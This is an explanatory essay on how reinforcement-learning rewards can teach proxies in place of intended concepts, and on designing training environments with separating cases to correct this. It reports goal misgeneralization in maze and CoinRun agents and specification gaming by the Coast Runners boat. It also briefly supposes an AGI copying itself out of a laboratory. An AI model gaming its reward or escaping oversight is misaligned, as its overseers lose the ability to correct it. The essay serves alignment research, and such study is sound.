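# Designing training environments that separate an intended concept from its proxies

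## How a reward can teach the wrong concept

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule supplied by the designers assigns a number to what happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Even with a correct scoring rule, the system can fail to learn the intended concept, which is what the designers want it to value or detect. If some other feature is always present in training alongside whatever earns the score, the system may learn to pursue that feature instead. Such a feature is called a proxy. The error stays hidden until the system meets a situation where either the proxy or the intended concept is present without the other. Some remedies keep the scoring rule and redesign the training environment so that the system meets such situations while it is still learning.

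### The mouse and the corner

The standard illustration is a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) modified a maze game from Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner instead of at a random location. The walls still differed from maze to maze, so the mouse could not rely on a memorised route, and it became good at finding its way. When the researchers put the cheese back in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

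A few terms help explain what went wrong. A level is one particular maze, with its walls, cheese and starting square for the mouse. The policy is the trained rule that turns what the mouse observes into its next move. The reward function is the fixed rule that assigns reward, such as 10 points for touching the cheese and nothing for anything else. The return is the total reward the mouse collects in one run, usually with later rewards counted slightly less. The value function is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation.

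Most of the trouble comes from the difference between the reward function and the value function. The reward function responds to what has actually happened. The value function estimates the future reward from situations that have not yet produced any, including ones that never occurred in training. In the maze, the reward function contained no mistake, since it always rewarded reaching the cheese and never rewarded reaching a corner in itself.

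The usual way to train a value function is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward that has just arrived to the estimate for the new situation, and moves its estimate for the previous situation part of the way towards that sum:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the old and new situations, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts the future slightly and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Over many runs, value spreads backwards from the cheese to the squares that lead to it.

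The formula has no term for the cause of the reward. Suppose a toy value function adds two features, "cheese here" and "upper right corner here", each multiplied by a learned weight that starts at zero. Every successful training run ends with both features active and a reward of 10 points. The update raises both weights until together they predict 10. If the features are equally strong, each ends up contributing 5 points. If the corner feature is twice as strong as the cheese feature, the ordinary gradient update leaves the value function predicting 2 points for cheese alone and 8 for an empty corner. In both cases the value function predicts every training reward perfectly, so no error remains to correct it.

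Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a real network, though real networks are not sums of two features. They examined a value function trained on another game, in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them.

It is hard to predict which feature will get the larger share. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler to learn than the intended concept, or that turn up more often along the way. The evidence on particular features is mixed. In a second maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, and it then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*,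 trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. When their agents faced pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training, one score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. So an agent can learn a fairly consistent ranking of objects even if its reward never depended on choosing between them.

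### The brain-like AGI picture

A mouse that runs to the wrong corner does no harm, but the same problem would be more serious in an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that works on the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, is concerned with this kind of system. Nobody has built one, and his account of the brain is a hypothesis, though it has sympathetic readers outside AI safety. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, for instance, calls it a remarkable synthesis of the literature.

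In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that does not. The learning part, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and initially produces noise. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows instructions from the genome. It treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and sends reward signals to the learning part. In an AGI of this design, programmers would write the code that replaces the genome's instructions.

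Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two learning algorithms that run side by side. One builds a world-model, a body of learned concepts and expectations about how things work. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates their world-model but doesn't want anything new. The other algorithm, temporal-difference learning or something close to it, uses the hand-coded reward to update desires, which are stored in the value function. Someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant will want to do it again.

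This arrangement is awkward because the hard-coded part cannot read the learned part. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent debt or soy sauce, because those representations form only through experience. A programmer who writes a reward function for a brain-like AGI has the same problem. The code can react to a signal fixed beforehand, such as a reading from a sugar sensor, but it cannot locate the concept of cheese in the world-model. When the reward arrives, several concepts may be active in the mouse's brain at once (cheese, corner, the end of a long corridor), and the reward indicates only that something good has happened. The learning algorithm has to divide the credit among those concepts.

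A reward can credit the wrong concept for more than one reason. Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* that many different value functions fit any given history of rewards but disagree about situations that have not come up yet. A mistaken belief about what caused the reward will also misdirect the credit. If Tessa punches someone in the stomach and the victim mistakes her for her twin sister Jessa, the victim will later flinch at Jessa. Finally, credit can go only to concepts that already exist in the world-model, which contains none early in training.

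Misplaced credit matters so much because the value function, not the reward function, determines which plans the system carries out. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score the drug as good, but only after the person took it. The person refuses because their value function evaluates the plan beforehand and scores it as bad. A mouse can learn after the event, since a wasted trip to the corner lowers the corner's value next time, but if a system copied itself out of the laboratory, the correction would come too late.

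### Four kinds of failure

Several failures look alike from outside, and redesigning the environment does not help equally with all of them.

Shortcut learning is the broadest term for this problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on the training data, and on new data from the same source, but fail on data that differ in some systematic way. In one example, a simple network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit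 the training pictures, so the network had no way to tell which one its designers intended, and an ordinary test on held-out pictures could not have exposed the mistake. Geirhos and colleagues note that even large, varied datasets contain systematic biases like these, so a bigger dataset is not a dependable fix.

They also tell a story about rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a painted maze, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were telling the paints apart by smell.

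Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns the wrong rule and pursues it competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent earned reward by following it. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that always used a wrong order, the agent kept following the bot, getting past every obstacle and accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe the reward as it received it.

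When Shah and colleagues turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure to generalize is plain incompetence, because the agent is not pursuing any goal. It also lowers the score less here, since an agent that does nothing or acts at random scores around 0 or 1, while one that follows the wrong partner scores much lower.

Langosco and colleagues quantified this distinction by comparing how probable an observed path would be if the agent were heading for some square with how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck. The method needs a list of possible goals and quickly requires too much computation in larger environments, so researchers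 mostly judge by watching the agent. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, an agent that could not do the task might count as having the wrong goal.

In specification gaming, the reward function itself is at fault. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI-controlled boat ran up points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course as its designers wanted. The boat does very well by the reward function its designers wrote, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent does badly by its own, like the mouse in the empty corner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the specification as incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization. The word "proxy" can mislead here because in work on reward hacking, a near-synonym for specification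 gaming, it means the written reward, whereas in the maze it means something the agent learned. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), for example, uses "proxy" for a reward that differs from the true one and by which the agent performs well while performing poorly by the true one.

### Making the proxy stop paying

Moving the cheese around during training corrects the weights in the toy value function. The mouse will sometimes reach an empty corner and receive 0 where the value function predicted 8, so the update lowers the corner's weight. At other times it will find cheese far from the corner and receive 10 where the value function predicted 2, so the update raises the cheese's weight. The only weights that now predict every reward are 10 for cheese and 0 for the corner. A separating case is a training situation in which pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended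 concept.

Shah and colleagues report an experiment in which adding such cases was enough. In a grid world, an agent earned reward for apples and lost it when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training, and in longer episodes they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also encountered stretches without monsters, where shields are useless. They behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes, the length used in the test.

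Separating cases would not have helped with the boat, because its reward function scored the wrong thing. They bring the value function closer to the reward function, which makes matters worse when the reward function is wrong. (Byrnes argues that updating desires too much and updating them too little are both dangerous.) Separating cases are meant for situations where the reward scores the training cases correctly, but those cases don't settle which concept is being rewarded.

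The three main methods differ in how they produce cases that separate the intended concept from its proxies. With random variation, a program randomly sets the position of the cheese, or any other feature that might serve as a proxy, for each level. With counterfactual data, the designers choose the feature and add copies of training examples in which only that feature is changed. With adversarial environment design, an algorithm keeps searching for levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return.

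## What it means for an environment to separate a concept from a proxy

All three methods aim to produce separating cases, so it helps to have an exact test for whether a maze is one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) provide such a test in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They treat a goal as a reward function, so a proxy is a second reward function for the same environment. For the mouse, the true goal gives 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal would give 1 point the first time the mouse reaches the corner. The proxy reward is used only to define what a mouse whose sole goal was the corner would do, not for training.

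### Distinguishing levels

Write $J_R(\pi,\theta)$ for the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $J_{\tilde R}(\pi,\theta)$ for its return under the proxy $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} J_{\tilde R}(\pi,\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi,\theta)$$

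A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than $C$ short of the best true return, so that for some $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal under $\tilde R$,

$$J_R(\tilde\pi,\theta)\ <\ \max_{\pi} J_R(\pi,\theta) - C$$

This is the formal counterpart of a separating case. With $C=0$, every level falls into one of the two classes. With a larger $C$, there can be levels in between, where pursuing the proxy loses some reward but never more than $C$. The two goals play different roles in these definitions because the aim is to determine whether training on a level penalises the mouse for chasing the corner.

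In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the maze, the corner is the top left one, and a run ends when the mouse gets the cheese or after 128 steps. If the cheese is in the corner, the level is non-distinguishing, since a shortest path to one is a shortest path to the other. If the cheese is somewhere else and the mouse can reach both places, the level is distinguishing, because a mouse that is optimal for the corner could go there and sit until time runs out. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns nothing. The level generator places walls at random and produces some mazes like this, so the actual share of distinguishing levels is slightly smaller than the nominal share.

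The phrase "at least one" matters because training on a $C$-distinguishing level may discourage some proxy-optimal policies much less than others. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the mouse starts 10 steps from the cheese and 10 steps from the corner, in opposite directions. Going straight to the cheese earns $0.99^{9}\approx 0.91$. Going to the corner and staying there earns nothing, so the level is $C$-distinguishing for every $C$ below 0.91. But the proxy rewards only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that goes there and then turns back to get the cheese is also optimal for the proxy, and it earns $0.99^{29}\approx 0.75$.

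A level can meet the definition without correcting the mouse that the designers are worried about. This happens when the only route to the corner runs through the cheese. The run ends at the cheese, so the mouse can never reach the corner. Every policy is then equally good for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. Yet a mouse that heads for the corner will run into the cheese and collect the full reward. This is presumably why the paper's full term is "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing". Designers who choose levels by hand should check that the likely proxy policies lose reward there, not just some conceivable one.

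A case can separate a concept from its proxy even when the proxy is present. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, a mouse collects keys and spends them on opening chests, and only the chests give reward. When there are 3 keys and 10 chests, collecting every key is roughly what a mouse good at opening chests would do. When there are 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that gathers all the keys first wastes time.

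The last definition describes the shift from training to deployment, in which the share of $C$-distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The original cheese experiment had $\alpha=0$ and $\beta$ close to 1. A small $\alpha$ is dangerous because, if returns run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always pursues the proxy optimally loses at most $\alpha$ in average training return, so it can look nearly optimal.

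Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they have found them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. I expect the second assumption to fail more often, because a programmer who never imagined cheese outside the corner has probably never checked how the code handles it. The researchers partly concede this when they note that reward functions may be wrong in such edge cases.

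### How fast a learner can tell the two apart

The definitions determine whether a level can penalise the proxy, but not how quickly a learner will respond to the penalty. A small linear example shows that the response can be very slow.

Take the toy value function again, with a weight $w_c$ on the concept and $w_p$ on the proxy. In a share $1-\alpha$ of cases both are present and the reward is 1. In a share $\alpha/2$ only the concept is present and the reward is 1. In the remaining $\alpha/2$ only the proxy is present and the reward is 0. Half the average squared error is then

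$$L=\tfrac12\Big[(1-\alpha)(w_c+w_p-1)^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(w_c-1)^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}w_p^2\Big]$$

For any $\alpha$ above zero, the only minimum is at $w_c=1$ and $w_p=0$, which is what the designers want. The time that gradient descent takes to get there depends on the curvature of $L$, meaning how steeply the error rises on the way out from the minimum. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1-\alpha/2 & 1-\alpha\\ 1-\alpha & 1-\alpha/2\end{pmatrix}$$

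and it has two natural directions. Along the "sum" direction both weights rise together, and the curvature is $2-3\alpha/2$. Along the "difference" direction one weight rises while the other falls, and the curvature is $\alpha/2$. Movement along the sum teaches the learner that the pair predicts reward. Movement along the difference teaches it which of the pair deserves the credit.

At $\alpha=0.02$ the curvatures are 1.97 and 0.01, so telling the concept from the proxy is about 197 times slower than learning that the pair predicts reward. With a step size of 0.01, the remaining error along the sum halves roughly every 35 updates, and the error along the difference roughly every 6,900. A learner that starts from zero quickly brings both weights to about one half, as the toy mouse did, and then separates them slowly. At the even split, the mean squared error has already fallen from 0.99 to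 0.005, so the loss curve would look as if training had finished.

At $\alpha=0$ the difference direction has no curvature, and training never moves the weights along it. While separating cases are rare, adding more helps roughly in proportion. The ratio falls from 197 to 37 at $\alpha=0.1$, and to 5 at $\alpha=0.5$.

This delay comes from gradient descent, not from a lack of information. Solving the least-squares problem exactly would give the right weights for any positive $\alpha$. Giving each weight its own step size based on its curvature would not help, because the two weights have the same curvature when each is considered alone. The figure of 197 is only a rough guide to real networks, but in them too a proxy can probably survive for a long time in an environment whose data rule it out.

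The example splits the separating cases evenly between concept without proxy and proxy without concept. A purely additive learner would do about as well with only one kind. If every separating case at $\alpha=0.02$ contained the concept alone, the smaller curvature would still be just under 0.01. A learner that can combine features logically needs both kinds, because the rule "cheese and corner together" fits every case except cheese alone, and the rule "cheese or corner" fits every case except a corner alone. Moving the cheese to a random square produces both kinds, provided the mouse sometimes visits the empty corner as well as the cheese.

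### Several proxies at once

Real training environments have many proxies, and separating each one from the concept individually is not enough. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner, on a dish and under a lamp. To break all three proxies, the designers add some levels where only the corner doesn't match the cheese, others where only the dish doesn't, and others where only the lamp doesn't. A mismatch can be either a proxy without cheese or cheese without that proxy.

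Every one of the three proxies now fails somewhere in training. But in any given level at most one of them is wrong, so the majority of the three is always right. A mouse that values any spot with at least two of corner, dish and lamp would earn every training reward without having learned anything about cheese. (The additive value function of the linear example could not use this trick, because it has to predict the exact reward and a sum of three proxies gives different totals for two and for three. Anything with a threshold in it can, and a single artificial neuron has one.)

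The standard remedy in experimental design is a full factorial design, which uses every combination of the factors equally often. One concept and three proxies, each either present or absent, give $2^4=16$ combinations. The cheese is then present half the time for each combination of proxies, so no rule based on the proxies alone can predict its presence better than chance.

Sixteen combinations are manageable, but the number doubles with each further proxy. Ten proxies would need 2,048 combinations and twenty would need about two million. Experimenters often economise with a fraction of the full design. Code presence as $+1$ and absence as $-1$, and keep only the 8 combinations in which

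$$c = p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

In this half fraction, the cheese is present exactly when an odd number of the three proxies are, so the product of the proxies predicts the concept perfectly. A designer would not discover this by checking every pair of features, because the concept has zero correlation with each proxy and the proxies have zero correlation with one another. A rule that uses only two of the proxies does no better than chance.

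| Design | Combinations | How often one proxy agrees with the concept | Rule on proxies alone that still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break one proxy at a time | 8 | 75% | Majority of the three |
| Half fraction | 8 | 50% | Product of the three |
| Full factorial | 16 | 50% | None |

Both designs with 8 combinations leave a wrong rule that matches the concept perfectly in training. The half fraction still seems much better, because it matters which wrong rules remain as well as whether any do. If learners favour rules that are simple to learn, as Langosco and colleagues expect, they could well learn a majority vote instead of the concept, whereas a rule about odd and even counts is hard for most networks to learn.

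The table also assumes that the designers have thought of every proxy. If they missed a fourth, such as a draught that always comes from the direction of the cheese, none of the three designs would separate it from the intended concept.

### How many environments are needed

Theorists have studied a more general version of this counting problem, mostly for classifiers. They define an environment as a source of data, such as one hospital, and the relationship between the proxies and the correct label differs from source to source. They usually assume unlimited data from every environment, so only the number of environments is limited.

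Invariant risk minimization, a training method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to exploit differences between training environments. It looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. If a type of scanner is strongly associated with a diagnosis in one hospital and weakly in another, no single weight for the scanner is best in both, so the method should drop it.

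Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when invariant risk minimization separates stable features from proxies. In their model, the stable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the average values of the $d_e$ proxy features shift between environments. When the observed data are a linear mixture of all these features, the method's best solution relies on proxies unless there are more than $d_e$ environments, in which case it uses only the stable features (apart from some degenerate cases). A hundred proxy features would need 101 environments, and they expect realistic problems to have far fewer environments than proxies.

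The proof works by constructing something like the majority vote. Let $\mu_e$ be the vector of average proxy values for the positive label in environment $e$, and $\sigma_e^2$ their variance. A weighted combination $v$ of the proxies looks stable if

$$v\cdot\mu_e = k\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{for every training environment } e$$

with the same constant $k$ throughout, because the best classifier on that combination is then identical everywhere. Each environment contributes one equation, and $v$ has $d_e$ unknowns. As long as there are no more equations than unknowns (and the averages are linearly independent), a solution exists, even though every individual proxy visibly changes from place to place.

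This counting argument fails when the mixture can be non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the proxies on data resembling the training environments and relies on them everywhere else. It satisfies the method's objective almost perfectly, but it can be wrong on nearly every case in a new environment where the proxies have reversed. To rule out such a predictor, the training environments would have to cover, at least roughly, the whole range of possible ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well.

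Other algorithms need fewer environments but rely on stronger assumptions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes that both the averages and the spread of the proxies vary at random between environments. Under these assumptions, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization still need a number of environments proportional to the number of proxies. The new algorithm takes a small batch of environments, discards combinations of features whose spread differs across the batch, and repeats with a fresh batch. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining proxies, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of proxies. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) proves that a constant number of environments can be enough for an algorithm that uses covariances, while a related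 algorithm that uses only averages needs a number proportional to the number of proxies.

I would not read much into the exact numbers, because they depend on bell-shaped distributions and on proxies that vary in exactly the way the algorithm requires. Chen and colleagues mention that they too have an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but describe it as extremely brittle.

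In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) drop nearly all of these assumptions. They assume only that some rule available to the learner does acceptably well in every environment, and that the training environments are a random sample. The number of training environments needed depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of environments such that, however the set is split in two, some available rule does well on one part and badly on the other. They show that this dimension is never much larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of rules is, so a learner with a limited class of rules needs only a limited number of environments.

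The guarantee allows failure in a small fraction of new environments, and that fraction may include every environment that separates the concept from the proxy. If 2% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner and the guarantee allows failure in 5%, a mouse that always runs to the corner still satisfies the guarantee.

Without random sampling, no number of environments is enough in general. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) notes that if all the observed environments are alike, there is little reason to expect what is learned from them to hold in a very different one. Each environment eliminates the rules that do badly there, and the data give no grounds for preferring one remaining rule to another. The paper therefore requires, at most, that a learner do about as well in a new environment as the worst remaining rule. If the cheese is always in the corner, training the mouse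 in a thousand mazes with different walls does no more to eliminate corner-seeking than training it in one.

### Choosing mazes to find out what a mouse wants

Far fewer environments are needed when someone can choose them freely. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this for a related problem, in which an observer tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behavior. In one example, a mouse always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may be that only $x$ is rewarding, or that another square $y$ is mildly rewarding too and the mouse passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. One maze can't distinguish these possibilities, but a second can show that $y$ is worth something, and a third can show that the mouse prefers $y$ at 4 steps to $x$ at 11.

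Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can arrange any transitions between $d$ squares, on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments are enough to find the reward of every square to within $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 for the worst square to 1 for the best. The experimenter first pairs up the squares and has the agent choose within each pair, all in one environment. This halves the candidates for best square, and repeating it leaves only one. The same procedure finds the worst. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst squares. By adjusting the odds of all the gambles at once, the experimenter narrows down the reward of every square. For 100 squares and a precision of 0.01, this takes roughly 20 environments.

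An experimenter who can only build walls does less well, but still benefits from choosing where to put them. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. A greedy algorithm picked each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error in estimating any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. With only one maze, the largest error was always above 5.

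Adding the same amount to every square's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change what the agent does in any maze, so you can't detect these differences from its behaviour. Amin and Singh treat them as a harmless choice of units. They also exclude the agent that is indifferent to everything, because it might behave in any way.

Later work reduces the number of environments further under particular assumptions about how the agent behaves. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an agent chooses with some randomness, observing it in sufficiently different environments recovers the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that as few as two environments can be enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment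 Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, and that environments chosen to complement one another reduce it.

Villin and colleagues also explain why two environments that are enough in theory may be a poor choice in practice, and their explanation is similar to the linear example. The curvature of their objective in a given direction measures how much the agent's behaviour would change if its reward changed in that direction. The larger the curvature, the fewer demonstrations are needed to determine the reward in that direction. If the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough. Their algorithm first visits each available environment to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to add the most information to the demonstrations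 already collected. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

All of this work infers a goal that the agent already has, rather than giving it one. Part of it should transfer to training, because a maze in which a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker behave differently is useful to both an observer and a trainer. The counts should not transfer, because a trainer can need many more separating cases than an observer. If an observer already knows that a mouse wants either cheese or corners, and that it pursues its goal well, one maze with the two in opposite directions shows which it wants. Training a mouse in the same maze might change its weights only slightly. In the linear example at $\alpha=0.02$, halving the error about which feature deserves the credit takes about 138 updates' worth of separating cases.

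## Random variation: which kind helps, and how much is needed

Training can require far more separating cases than designers would want to build by hand. The easiest way to get them is to have a program generate the levels and make some of its choices at random. Two techniques for this, procedural generation and domain randomization, predate the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Researchers developed both for other purposes, so neither guarantees variation that separates the concept from its proxies.

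### Levels made by a program

In procedural generation, a program builds each level by following a recipe in which the designer has fixed some steps and left others random. Procgen's maze game starts with every square walled off from its neighbours. The program goes through the walls in random order and removes each one that separates two squares not yet connected, until there is a path between any two squares. Then it puts the cheese on a random square. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simpler recipe, which turns each square of a 13-by-13 grid into wall with 25% probability and then puts the cheese and the mouse on free squares. Either program can produce as many mazes as needed.

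Random variation was originally meant to stop agents from memorising levels. An agent trained on a few fixed levels can earn full reward by memorising a sequence of moves, but it fails as soon as a wall moves. Cobbe and colleagues, who created the platform game CoinRun and then the Procgen suite, proposed varied sets of levels to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues point out that Procgen draws its training and test levels from the same distribution. Such a test can expose memorising but not reliance on a proxy.

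### Randomizing what should not matter

Domain randomization comes from robotics. Training a robot on real hardware is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers prefer simulators, but no simulator matches reality exactly. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) varied the simulated images as much as they could rather than trying to make them realistic. They hoped the network would then treat real images as just another variation.

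Neural networks were trained in simulation to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator placed the target at random among up to ten other objects and randomized the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the texture of every surface. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks in arbitrary colours, unlike those of a real room. On real photographs, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of the best networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

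Because the target's colour was random, it carried no information about which object was the target, and the network could use only size and shape. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses this as a formula. Let $x$ be the relevant properties of a scene, such as the object's position, and $e$ the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. The simulator draws the two independently and renders an image $o(x,e)$ with the correct answer $y$. Training then minimises the average error

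$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,e}\big[\,\ell(o(x,e),\,y)\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If $y$ doesn't depend on $e$, knowing the texture never helps to predict the answer, and training pushes the network towards ignoring it. The argument needs $x$ and $e$ to be independent. If the simulator drew many different textures but always gave the target a red one, the textures would be varied and the network could still find the target by its colour.

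Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time to measure its effect. Removing other objects from the training images hardly changed the average error when the target stood alone on the real table (1.5 cm instead of 1.3), but raised it from 1.8 cm to 7.2 when other objects were present. The other kinds of variation were therefore no substitute for training with clutter. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference, and keeping the simulated camera fixed raised the error slightly. Textures needed a lot of variety, since accuracy dropped considerably with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lighting.

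The range of the variation also matters. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers build a simulator close to the real setting, calibrate it, and then randomize around it so that the random versions cover what the robot will meet. Tobin and colleagues put the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood, moved it within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, and kept the height of the table fixed. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a detector trained this way could estimate an object's distance from how high it appears in the image, and its estimates would probably be wrong for objects on a lower table.

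In reinforcement learning, the term now covers any training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The algorithm draws a batch of levels, lets the agent play them, adjusts the policy towards higher average return and repeats. The levels can come from any procedural generator, including one that always puts the cheese in the same place.

### The coin that never moved

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Their standard set-up used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps, so the agents saw widely varied terrain. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

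They then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. Randomizing 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. Out of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000. The share of levels that actually separated getting the coin from reaching the end must have been smaller still, since a randomly placed coin sometimes lies on the route to the end, where an agent that ignores it picks it up anyway.

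To allow for such accidents, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Even agents trained without a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have weakly attracted them. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found no sign of this attraction. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the moved coin was visible.

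The replication by Shah and colleagues used about 100 million levels, a network with memory and a different learning algorithm. It also varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, instead of how often the coin moved. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Coin positions came in steps of 10% of the level's length, so this range apparently held just three, at 80%, 90% and 100%. A small displacement was enough, though it occurred in a large share of the levels.

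Langosco and colleagues also checked which proxy their original agent had learned, because an agent that runs to the end of the level could be heading for the wall there or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 runs in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. But the agent's value function gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different proxies from the same levels. Moving the coin separates it from both proxies. A designer who had examined only the value function might have moved the wall instead, and a policy of moving right would still have earned full reward.

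This matters for a brain-like AGI, where the value function decides which plans the system carries out. In the agents tested here, the value function only guides training, and the policy picks the moves by itself. The coin experiments measured how the policy behaved, so they don't show how many moved coins it would take to correct a value function.

### How far the cheese has to move

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, and used a larger region for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

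This is less surprising given how little reward the mouse loses by going to the corner first. Suppose the cheese is 6 steps from the corner, so the detour adds 12 steps to the mouse's route. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the mouse loses about 1.2% of the reward. A mouse that heads for the upper right and turns towards the cheese once it gets close loses even less, and possibly nothing. Moving the cheese around inside the region separates it from the corner, but the cheese is still always near the corner, so the area around the corner becomes the proxy.

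It is harder to say why three coin positions were enough in CoinRun. One possible reason is that CoinRun's view moves with the character, so a coin looks much the same wherever it is in the level. The maze agent, by contrast, sees the whole maze at once, so the upper right of the picture is always the upper right of the maze. The two studies also used different algorithms and very different numbers of levels, so there may be no single explanation.

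Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed the two designs. In most of their training levels the cheese was exactly in the corner, and in the rest it was somewhere in a square region around the corner. Domain randomization did badly on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the size of that region.

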